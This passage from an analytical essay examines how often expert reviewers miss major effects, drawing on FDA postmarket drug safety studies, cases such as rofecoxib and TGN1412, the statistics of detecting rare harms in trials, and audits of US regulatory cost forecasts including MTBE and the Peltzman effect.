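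Modest (2017), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, lists the three withdrawn drugs as valdecoxib, tegaserod and efalizumab. Valdecoxib was a painkiller, tegaserod treated irritable bowel syndrome and efalizumab treated psoriasis.

### Which drugs had more safety events

Downing and colleagues also tested whether any factors known at approval were associated with more events later. In this table, a rate ratio of 2 means twice as many events as in the comparison group over the same length of time.

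| Known at approval | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric illness | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review took less than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a stand-in measure, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, thought the higher rate among these drugs showed that persistently speeding up evaluation could compromise safety, according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

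Other evidence on speed is mixed. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs in which those on faster pathways averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, against 0.68 for the rest. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up approval. The rate of new boxed warnings or withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. But in the 2017 study, the drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer than half as many events. One plausible explanation is that simple applications pass quickly, while a decision just before the deadline is a sign that reviewers still had doubts. If so, the doubts and the later harm may share a cause, and more time might not have helped.

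The result for psychiatric drugs is the largest and the least certain. By the tenth year, 60 per cent of them had had an event, compared with 21.4 per cent of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Part of the gap may arise because the FDA sometimes issues one warning for a whole class of drugs. In 2004 it presented an analysis of trials of nine antidepressants in children, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among those taking the drugs. It then put a boxed warning on all antidepressants. A single finding of this kind adds an event for every drug in the class that a study covers.

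Modest also reports that the first drugs of their kind had no more events than later imitations. This is surprising if unfamiliarity is the main reason reviewers miss harms, as it seemed to be for large dams.

### Newer drugs

The newest large study covers 560 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019, with follow-up to the end of 2024. By then, 23.2 per cent had been subject to at least one safety action, according to the *American Journal of Managed Care*.

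That is lower than 32 per cent, but this does not show that new drugs have become safer. The 560 drugs include those from the decade that Downing and colleagues studied. If both studies counted in the same way, at least 71 of the roughly 130 affected drugs date from that decade. That leaves at most 59 of about 340 newer drugs, or 17 per cent. But a drug approved in 2019 had been on sale for only about five years, and half of the first events in the older group came more than 4.2 years after approval, so the figure for the newer drugs will probably rise.

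*Postmarket drug safety-related actions* mainly tested the effect of a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs after approval. The first safety action came somewhat sooner for drugs approved under the law, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Safety actions have been more common for cancer drugs with accelerated approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of the 52 that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) had at least one, after a median of 2.2 years. But they used a broader definition, which included additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" section of the label. Only six drugs gained a boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals together affected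 at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent), and fewer if any drug had more than one of these.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. All the trials of a new drug together usually include fewer than 3,000 people, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, and researchers commonly exclude anyone who is pregnant, has other illnesses or takes several medicines. Once the drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it to people in all these groups, often for years.

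Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of the n patients in a trial is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a risk if it would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest risk compatible with a trial with no cases is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

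By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients on a drug suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

When a harm affects 1 user in 5,000, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 patients is (4,999/5,000)^1,000, or about 82 per cent. If a million people then take the drug, it will harm about 200 of them. The table gives the same calculation for other risks.

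| True risk | Chance of no case among 1,000 patients | Chance of no case among 3,000 patients | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 82% | 55% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% | 100 |

The numbers refer to people who take the drug. If half the people in a 1,000-person trial receive a placebo, the chance of missing the 1-in-5,000 harm rises to 90 per cent. A company would need to give the drug to about 15,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, and one case would rarely prove that the drug caused the harm.

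Reviewers could do everything right and still miss such a harm. The rule of three also assumes that the patients resemble later users, that the trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear and that somebody recognises each case. The assumption about trial length did not hold for efalizumab, because the patients who developed a rare brain infection had typically taken it for more than three years.

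Recognising a drug's harms depends partly on how reports are grouped. Racoosin (2025), a recently retired FDA safety official, gives an example with 200 patients in the talk *Accumulated wisdom from 3 decades of pre- and postmarket safety review*. Eight reports of eye trouble appear under six codes, such as "vision blurred" and "diplopia" (double vision). No code exceeds 1 per cent of patients, so each looks trivial in a long table. Grouped as vision disorders, the reports come to 4 per cent.

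### Rofecoxib and the meaning of a signal

The calculation above applies to harms that patients would almost never suffer without the drug. Many drugs instead make a common illness somewhat more common, which is much harder to detect. Suppose a drug causes one extra case of an illness in every 500 users. If patients almost never get the illness otherwise, a trial with 1,500 people on the drug has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If the illness is a heart attack, which 1 in 100 of these patients would have had anyway, the drug raises the rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Researchers would then need about 43,000 people on the drug and as many on a placebo for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

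Reports from doctors have the same weakness. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The FDA keeps a list of "designated medical events", such as certain severe skin reactions, that are rare and often caused by drugs. Its staff take even a few reports of these events seriously, but Racoosin notes that the list is not meant to include events common in the general population.

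Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to damage the stomach less than older drugs did. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Pharmacologists already had a theoretical reason to worry, because the drug suppressed a substance that helps prevent blood clots. Before approval, an FDA medical reviewer noted that there were too few data to say whether it raised the risk of clotting.

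In 2000, a trial called VIGOR produced a clear signal that rofecoxib might raise the risk of heart attacks. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Serious stomach problems were about half as common on rofecoxib, but in the full count 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

The argument was mainly about whether this difference arose because rofecoxib caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. VIGOR could not settle this because it had no placebo group. Merck favoured the view that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. Critics replied that the protective effect would have to be implausibly large. FDA advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, and in April 2002 the agency added the results to the label, without a boxed warning. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004,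 after a trial against placebo found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking rofecoxib. In 2005 the FDA epidemiologist David Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

A reviewer had raised the question at approval and left it open, so this was not an omitted effect. From 2000 it was a discounted effect, because the people who could have acted had seen the signal and doubted it. A larger trial against naproxen would have led to the same argument over more data, whereas an early trial against placebo could have settled it.

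### TGN1412 and the wrong animal

On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, had cleared the trial. Six of the eight healthy male volunteers received the drug, and the other two received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes all six were ill, and they soon needed intensive care for failing organs. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

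TGN1412 activated T cells, which help direct the immune system, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. The German company TeGenero hoped the drug would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by multiplying the T cells that restrain other immune cells. In the volunteers, T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation.

The regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing error. Relative to body weight, the men had received one five-hundredth of the dose that macaque monkeys had tolerated, and the antibody bound to the monkeys' CD28 as it did to the human version. Scientists later found that macaques lack CD28 on the T cells that probably released most of the cytokines in the men. Laboratory tests on human cells had not produced the reaction either, because the antibody triggers it when fixed to a surface but not when floating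 in solution.

The developers had considered cytokine release, but the animal results reassured them and the regulator. The effect is therefore better described as badly misjudged than as omitted.

Small sample size did not cause this failure. The drug harmed all six men who received it, and testing a thousand more macaques would not have revealed the danger. The case appears in none of the rates above because the MHRA had approved an experiment rather than a product. One purpose of a first trial in humans is to find dangers that animal tests miss. This trial could have done that without injuring all six men, but staff gave the doses about ten minutes apart, too quickly to learn from the first man's reaction. Regulators later called for longer gaps.

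### What the 32 per cent counts

Only 3 of the 222 drugs (1.4 per cent) left the market for safety reasons, so the 2017 result does not mean that the FDA wrongly approved a third of new drugs. The two strongest measures are boxed warnings and withdrawals. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that doctors can still prescribe a drug with a boxed warning, keeping the risk in mind, while a withdrawal means that the risk cannot be managed well enough for the approved use.

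Several other studies counted boxed warnings and withdrawals separately. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used the FDA's internal database of conventional drugs for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. MDedge's *Drug black box warnings post Vioxx withdrawal* describes a study of drugs and biologics, and *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers medicines for rare diseases.

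| Study | Drugs | Boxed warning after approval | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues | 219, approved before 2010 | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| MDedge | 522, approved 1996–2012 | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | 214, approved 1999–2018 | 14.5% | None |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | 11.5% | 3.8% |

Several studies found that about one drug in seven gained a boxed warning after approval. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same drugs appear in more than one study. Some studies differ. For example, *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found a new boxed warning for 14 of 37 cancer drugs (38 per cent).

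Some of these warnings concern risks that the reviewers already knew about. Of the 214 rare-disease drugs, 31 had a boxed warning added or changed after approval, but 23 of those had carried one from the start, which the FDA later reinforced. Only the other 8 got their first boxed warning after approval. In the study that MDedge describes, 50 of the 522 drugs (about 10 per cent) had a boxed warning only after approval, and another 25 had one both before and after.

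Schick and colleagues found, though, that when a drug already had a boxed warning, later ones tended to come from new safety information unrelated to the original. Drugs approved with a boxed warning were also 3.88 times as likely to get another.

A warning can also be wrong. The FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. Reports of depression, psychosis and suicide among users emerged in mid-2007, and in July 2009 the agency required a boxed warning and ordered a large randomised trial. In the trial, serious psychiatric events were about equally common on varenicline, another drug, nicotine patches and placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016. A count of all boxed warnings issued would still include varenicline as a safety failure.

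These objections all suggest that 32 per cent overstates the miss rate. But the studies count only regulatory actions, so they leave out undetected harms, and a modest increase in a common illness is the kind of harm most likely to go undetected. Downing and colleagues also left out lesser label changes, some of which may describe serious harm. One in seven is a more reasonable rough estimate than one in three, though it could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

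### Late warnings as a sign of good surveillance

Ross read the 2017 results differently. In his view, the FDA's safety communications show that the agency "is doing a good job" of following new drugs. A regulator that didn't monitor drugs after approval would record no new safety problems.

There is good evidence that closer monitoring leads to more warnings. MDedge reports that 81 per cent of the late warnings or withdrawals in its 522-drug study came after 2004, when the FDA began to strengthen its surveillance. The 2007 law required the agency to build a system that could analyse the records of at least 100 million patients by 2012. Among the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 12 of the 13 with safety analyses in their required follow-up trials had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses where it already expected safety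 problems, so the difference may not be entirely due to better detection.

Ross is right that the number of warnings is a poor measure of how well the whole system works. But a correct warning means that patients were exposed, typically for several years, to a risk their doctors did not fully know about. Good surveillance shortens that period but does not change what the reviewers foresaw at approval, which is what a miss rate is meant to measure.

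### Had reviewers flagged the harms?

The best evidence comes from Japan, where every new drug has a published risk management plan. The plan lists "identified" risks, which are backed by good evidence, and "potential" risks, which are suspected but not confirmed. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) compares the first plans for 38 drugs approved between April 2014 and March 2015 with their plans eight years later.

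By then the plans listed 198 identified risks. Of these, 155 (78 per cent) had been identified at approval, 14 (7 per cent) had been listed as potential risks, and 29 (15 per cent) were new. About a third of the 43 risks that experts confirmed only after approval were therefore already in the original plans. The other two thirds look like omitted effects.

That fraction excludes drugs that left the market within eight years, which may include the worst surprises, and it counts risks without weighing how many people each one hurt. New uses of a drug may also have brought out some of the risks. The 15 drugs that gained a further approval during the eight years account for about 41 of the 52 added safety concerns of all kinds, though more patients and more occasions to revise the plan would also lead to more additions.

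A long list of suspected risks has limited value as a forecast. The first plans named 119 potential risks. After eight years, experts had confirmed 14 and removed none from the list, leaving 105 unresolved.

Schick and colleagues found that neither the size of a drug's trials nor the timing of its review predicted a later boxed warning or withdrawal, and they concluded that such events "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they tested only features that are easy to quantify. The 2004 antidepressant warning came from trials that the manufacturers had already run. The FDA asked them to search their databases for possible suicidal behaviour, and specialists who did not know which treatment each patient had received sorted the cases into consistent categories. For some of those drugs, at least part of the evidence had existed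 for years before anyone organised it well enough to see the pattern.

Reviewers may also know about a side effect but underestimate it. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared early and updated reports of the same cancer trials. The early reports systematically understated how much more toxic the new drug was than the comparison treatment. Because the error was systematic, reviewers could reasonably allow for it in advance.

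Other harms come from "off-label" uses, which the FDA never approved. Doctors have long injected steroids near the spine to treat back pain, and a few patients have suffered serious neurological damage. Racoosin describes this as a case where the agency had to deal with the dangers of an off-label use. If the original reviewers had to judge only the uses that the company proposed, the damage was an out-of-scope effect.

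MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval*, read the FDA's files for 174 drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found recorded disagreements among reviewers for 42 of them. In 12 cases staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug, and the agency attached follow-up studies or special risk controls to 11 of those approvals. If the drugs that divided the staff later proved more dangerous than the others, many late warnings would concern harms that reviewers had raised and the agency had discounted. MacGregor and colleagues did not test this, and it may become harder to test because the FDA has moved towards publishing one integrated review instead of a separate review from each discipline.

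## How accurate are government forecasts of what a regulation will do?

An agency that writes a regulation has to predict how people will behave, as well as the chemistry or engineering involved. Economists who have compared some of these predictions with what happened find that US agencies overestimate the cost of their rules more often than they underestimate it, and that many rules achieve less than the agency expected. In these comparisons, economists rarely look for effects that the agency did not list.

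### What a regulatory impact analysis predicts

For a pollution rule, the agency estimates how many factories the rule will affect, how much they pollute now, how much each will have to spend, and how much pollution the rule will prevent. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) uses a hypothetical rule to show how each of these estimates can be wrong independently of the others. In the example, the agency expects 100 factories to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 each.

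| | Forecast | Equipment is cheaper | Factories were already cleaner | Factories comply poorly | Several errors at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Emissions before | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Emissions after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per factory | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
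| Total reduction | 7,500 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

In the last column, the agency forecast the total cost exactly but was wrong about the number of factories, their emissions and the price of the equipment. An auditor who checked only the total cost would find no errors.

Agencies also leave out some costs. According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies routinely count what firms spend to buy and run equipment, but rarely count the government's own enforcement costs. They do not count managers' lost time or investments that firms forgo. They only sometimes consider whether a rule will move pollution from, say, air to water.

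### The world without the rule

An agency's forecast compares a future with the rule to a future without it. Researchers who do an ex post study, after the rule takes effect, can observe only what happened with the rule. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell after Congress passed new limits in 1990. But railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the West cheaper to ship, and this and other unrelated changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law. Crediting the whole fall to the law would therefore overstate its effect.

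The most common solution is to compare the outcome with something similar that the rule did not affect. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes a study of an FDA rule meant to keep one type of salmonella out of eggs. Other types of salmonella are common in poultry but not in eggs, and share many of the same risk factors, so the researcher used illnesses from those types as a comparison. If both kinds of illness fall by, say, 10 per cent, the rule probably had no effect. The study could not rule out that the egg rule had no effect.

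This method fails if the rule also changes the comparison group. For instance, when regulated factories raise their prices, unregulated competitors may produce and pollute more. Researchers sometimes instead use a computer model, the price of pollution permits, or the baseline from the agency's original analysis. An ex post figure is therefore also an estimate, but it is based on better data.

### Why costs came in below forecast

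Harrington and colleagues looked for every rule that had both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study, and found 25. Most came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They called a forecast accurate if the later study's figure was within 25 per cent of it or within the agency's own stated range.

| Forecast of | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unclear |
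|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Size of the reduction | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the government underestimated total costs for 6 rules, but the paper's results show that it underestimated cost per unit for 6 rules and total costs for only 2. In the journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) extended the sample to 28 rules and found that the government had overestimated total costs for 14 and underestimated them for 3.

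Unforeseen innovation explains some of the overestimates. In 1974 OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. A consultant had put the cost at $1 billion, but industry spent about a quarter of that, partly because a new way of stripping the chemical out of the plastic came on the market within a year. Agencies have trouble allowing for such inventions because the law often requires them to show that a known technology can meet the standard. They estimate the cost of that technology, but firms use it only if they find nothing cheaper.

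Other rules cost less than forecast because they reduced pollution or exposure less than expected. Consultants expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to comply with OSHA's rule on coke ovens. The companies spent $5–7 million, largely because they did not fully comply. For four of the 12 rules whose total cost agencies had overestimated, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had expected. Agencies also sometimes worked from old data and overestimated how much pollution or exposure there was to remove.

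The rule-making process also pushes cost estimates upwards. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before they issue it, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that many do not update the cost estimate. Firms also complain loudly when an estimate is too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. This may be why the errors run the opposite way from those in the mining and dam studies, where forecasts tended to make the project look better than it was. The agency is the proponent of its own rule, but the people who will pay for it read the analysis closely and send in objections.

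The sample may exaggerate how often agencies overestimate costs. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits or road charges, which few regulations use, and agencies overestimated costs for seven of those eight. Economists like such policies and are more likely to study them. For EPA and OSHA rules taken separately, forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as too high.

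### Later audits and Simpson's doubts

Morgenstern collected nine newer case studies containing 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Forecasts of cost were too high in 10 comparisons, too low in 2 and accurate in none. Forecasts of benefits or effectiveness were too high in 10, too low in 6 and accurate in 6. These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two studies, one of energy standards for five household appliances and one of a single loan programme in four states.

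The largest error was an underestimate of cost. A 2010 rule required fuel companies to blend more biofuel into petrol and diesel. The EPA had assumed that producers would soon make ethanol cheaply from grasses and farm waste, but they did not. In 2013 the price of the credits that companies used to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 per cent, though speculation probably caused part of the gap.

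Evidence also shows that agencies overestimate how many lives a rule will save. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, researchers who studied six OSHA safety rules found that the agency had overestimated the fall in deaths from every one. OSHA expected its scaffolding rule to prevent about 42 deaths, but deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

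In the most careful review of cost forecasts, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules, finding two forecasts probably too high and one about right. They declined to say whether the EPA tends to overestimate costs.

They were more confident that the EPA had often misjudged what firms would do. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in a different way than the EPA expected. The EPA expected most car plants to install expensive equipment to capture paint fumes, but car makers switched to cleaner paints. Some paper mills moved away from bleached products, so they had less need for new pollution controls. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives to a new standard within ten years, but they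 rebuilt only 6 per cent, perhaps to put off the expense. Such errors matter beyond the cost estimate because a firm that does something unexpected may also cause side effects that nobody looked for.

David Simpson, an economist then at the EPA, questioned whether such audits show bias at all. His 2011 paper, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, considers a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the best forecast is 100. Dividing the forecast by the outcome gives 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150. These average 1.33, so an unbiased forecaster seems to overestimate costs by a third. Dividing the outcome by the forecast instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

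Counting overestimates can also mislead. Suppose nine rules cost $60 million each and a tenth costs $460 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million for each will be right on average but too high for nine of the ten. Simpson thought the costs of real regulations were probably skewed like this, with a few very expensive exceptions.

Simpson therefore tested for bias differently, by fitting a straight line to the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, which is consistent with forecasts being right on average. But any slope from about 0.77 to 1.13 would also fit the data, so there could still be a moderate bias. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch and only one came from the EPA.

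The individual forecasts were poor even if the average was not, with the ratio of forecast to actual cost ranging from about 0.2 to 11. Simpson also cites a 2005 White House budget office review of 40 rules, in which over- and underestimates were more balanced than in the other audits. Cost forecasts were too high for 16 rules, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. This evidence suggests that agencies often misjudge costs badly, and that they probably err on the high side somewhat more often than not.

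### What the audits leave out

All these studies score the costs and benefits that the agency listed. They seldom look for effects that it did not list, and any side effects they do mention are usually in a comment or a footnote.

In 1975 Singapore began charging drivers to enter its business district in the morning. Planners expected traffic there to fall by 25 to 30 per cent, and it fell by between a third and a half. Harrington and colleagues score this as a larger reduction than forecast, and mention separately that drivers took other routes and worsened congestion elsewhere in the city. They also note that the EPA's rule on coke ovens seems to have added to a rise in coke imports, which would move some of the pollution abroad.

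In a footnote, Morgenstern describes front-loading washing machines, which met new energy standards at a lower price than expected, but whose makers later had to compensate some owners for mould. Morgenstern also describes a study of sulphur dioxide permit trading, which let power stations in the sparsely populated West sell permits to stations in the East, where more people lived near the pollution. In 2002, the only year studied, damage to health was several billion dollars higher than it would have been without trading.

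Researchers found these effects because they happened to look for them or because somebody sued. Nobody has searched a representative sample of rules for omitted effects, so the audits cannot show how often an agency misses a major one.

### MTBE in petrol and in wells

MTBE, or methyl tertiary-butyl ether, is a liquid that American refiners began to add to petrol in 1979 to replace the octane that lead had provided. It contains oxygen, which helps fuel burn more completely. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required petrol in the country's smoggiest cities to contain at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight from 1995. Refiners could have used ethanol, but most outside the Midwest chose MTBE because it was easier to ship by pipeline. MTBE typically made up about 11 per cent of the fuel.

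Petrol often leaks from underground tanks. Soil holds back many of petrol's ingredients, and bacteria break them down, but MTBE dissolves easily in water, travels about as fast as the groundwater and breaks down slowly. People can taste or smell it at a few dozen parts per billion. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, shut wells that had supplied about half of its drinking water. In 1999 an expert panel appointed by the EPA reported that 5 to 10 per cent of water supplies in areas that used a lot of additives like MTBE contained detectable MTBE, and that about 1 per cent contained more than 20 parts per billion. The panel recommended a large cut in MTBE use, although it also credited the new petrol with substantial reductions in air pollution. Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005, and refiners soon stopped using MTBE.

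Several people had warned of this before the 1990 law. In 1984 Barbara Mickelson, an environmental engineer at Exxon, estimated that cases of well contamination would triple if the company used MTBE widely in its petrol. In 1986 Peter Garrett and two colleagues, who had investigated polluted wells in Maine, recommended that companies either stop using MTBE or store the fuel in double-walled tanks. In 1987 EPA staff noted that MTBE had reached drinking water in four states and that leaking tanks could make the problem grow quickly.

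This was a discounted effect for Exxon, and in 2009 a jury ordered the company to pay New York City about $105 million. It is harder to classify for Congress, because a memo in an agency's files may never reach the people who write a law. The EPA had already told owners in 1988 to upgrade or replace old tanks to stop the leaks, but it gave them until December 1998, nearly four years after the new petrol went on sale. Better coordination between the two programmes might have prevented much of the damage without any new science.

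An audit of the petrol rule's costs would not reveal any of this. The EPA had predicted that the new fuel would cost refiners 2.3 cents more per gallon, and in 1998 the price difference was 2.0 cents in California, 2.3 in New York and 1.8 in Texas. Harrington and colleagues rated that forecast accurate in January 1999, almost three years after Santa Monica closed its wells. Their account mentions public worry about MTBE's health effects but not groundwater, because they were checking costs.

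### Peltzman and the safer car

In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975) that those studies had ignored how drivers would respond. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash may accept a higher chance of crashing in return for a quicker journey.

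This effect could in theory cancel the benefit. If the features cut a driver's risk of death in a crash by a sixth, as the 20 per cent figure implies, then 20 per cent more crashes would leave drivers no safer (5/6 × 1.2 = 1). Pedestrians, whom a padded dashboard does not protect, would be worse off.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965 and used it to estimate how many people would have died in later years without the standards. Actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted. Fewer people died inside cars than expected, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that the standards had saved virtually no lives overall. Economists now call this kind of response the Peltzman effect.

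The general idea had appeared in print by 1938, when the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn how quickly they could stop and would leave a smaller safety margin. The engineers who estimated the benefits of the 1960s standards could have known of this possibility.

Later research supports a weaker version of Peltzman's claim. His result depends heavily on a modelled estimate of what would have happened without the federal standards, in years when many other things were changing. In 1981 Leon Robertson, a critic of the study, compared cars built to the standards with older ones and found fewer deaths among occupants and no increase in deaths among other road users. A 1984 study by Robert Crandall and John Graham found some sign of riskier driving, but the standards saved many lives on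 balance. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat-belt laws and found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant evidence of more careless driving.

Drivers may change how they drive more when they can feel a safety feature working. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than those without and had about as many accidents. Seat belts and padded dashboards don't affect how a car handles, so they give drivers less reason to change their habits.

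A reviewer in 1966 who ignored changes in drivers' behaviour would have somewhat overestimated the benefits, while one who accepted that those changes would cancel the benefits entirely would have rejected rules that saved many lives. Listing the side effect would have been of limited use without a good estimate of its size.

### Do reviewers look harder for harms than for extra benefits?

*Risk versus Risk* (1995), by John Graham and the lawyer Jonathan Wiener, is about side effects of this kind. They used the term "countervailing risk" for a new harm created by a measure against another harm, and wanted regulators to look for such risks systematically. They classified these risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If safer cars lead to more pedestrian deaths, the type of harm is the same but the victims differ. MTBE replaced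 some air pollution with water pollution, and many of the people who drank the water lived outside the smoggy cities.

Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, both lawyers, replied in "The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis" (2002) that this approach examined only the harmful side effects. A rule can also have benefits beyond its purpose, as when a limit on one pollutant leads a factory to install equipment that removes others. They argued that scholars, courts and the White House office that reviews regulations had paid much more attention to countervailing risks than to these ancillary benefits, which made regulation look worse than it was. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not properly weighed the dangers of the substitutes.

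This is partly true, but agencies have good reason to find extra benefits, and they often do. Harrington and colleagues describe EPA analyses from the early 1990s that counted better fuel economy as a benefit of limits on car emissions, and fewer mineral deposits in pipes as a benefit of a limit on lead in drinking water. In the EPA's analysis of its 2012 rule on mercury from power stations, the expected cuts in fine particles brought the benefits above the costs, according to the Cato Institute article. So the imbalance that Rascoff and Revesz described may partly arise because agencies look for benefits while their reviewers and opponents look for harms. Neither side in the dispute measured how many extra benefits or harms official reviews had missed.

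Both sides have since run the White House office. Graham led it from 2001 to 2006 and issued *Circular A-4*, the government's instructions for regulatory analysis, in 2003. Revesz became its head in 2023 and replaced the circular that November. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the government to restore the 2003 version.

That version asks analysts to look beyond a rule's direct effects to important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks, and to hold both to the same standard of evidence. One countervailing risk it mentions is that stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks might make the trucks less safe. It suggests starting with a list of possible side effects, but says that highly speculative or minor ones may not be worth a formal analysis. Analysts have to make that judgement early, when they know least about the effect. In 1987 someone could have called MTBE in drinking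 water a minor problem, because it had been found in only four states.

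## How often, then, do expert reviewers miss a major effect?

The rate varies by field. About one new drug in seven gains a boxed warning after approval, and planners of large dams have probably been surprised more often than that. Reviewers who approve insects for release to control weeds have a much better record. Nobody has measured how often agencies overlook a major effect of a regulation.

### Four counts that measure different things

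The main audits differ in what they counted, how long they waited and which kinds of miss they could detect.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Follow-up | Result | Misses it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British planning projects | Inaccurate predictions | 488 predictions from 28 projects | No common period | 21%, plus six unpredicted impacts | Misjudged effects and a few omitted ones |
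| World Commission on Dams | Ecosystem effects that nobody anticipated | All recorded ecosystem effects at 87 dams | From a few years to over 50 | Almost 60% | Omitted effects |
| Downing and colleagues | Drugs with a postmarket safety event | 222 drugs | Median 11.7 years | 32% | Omitted, misjudged and discounted effects, mixed together |
| Harrington and colleagues | Rules whose total cost the agency got wrong | 25 rules | No common period | 12 too high, 2 too low | Misjudged effects |

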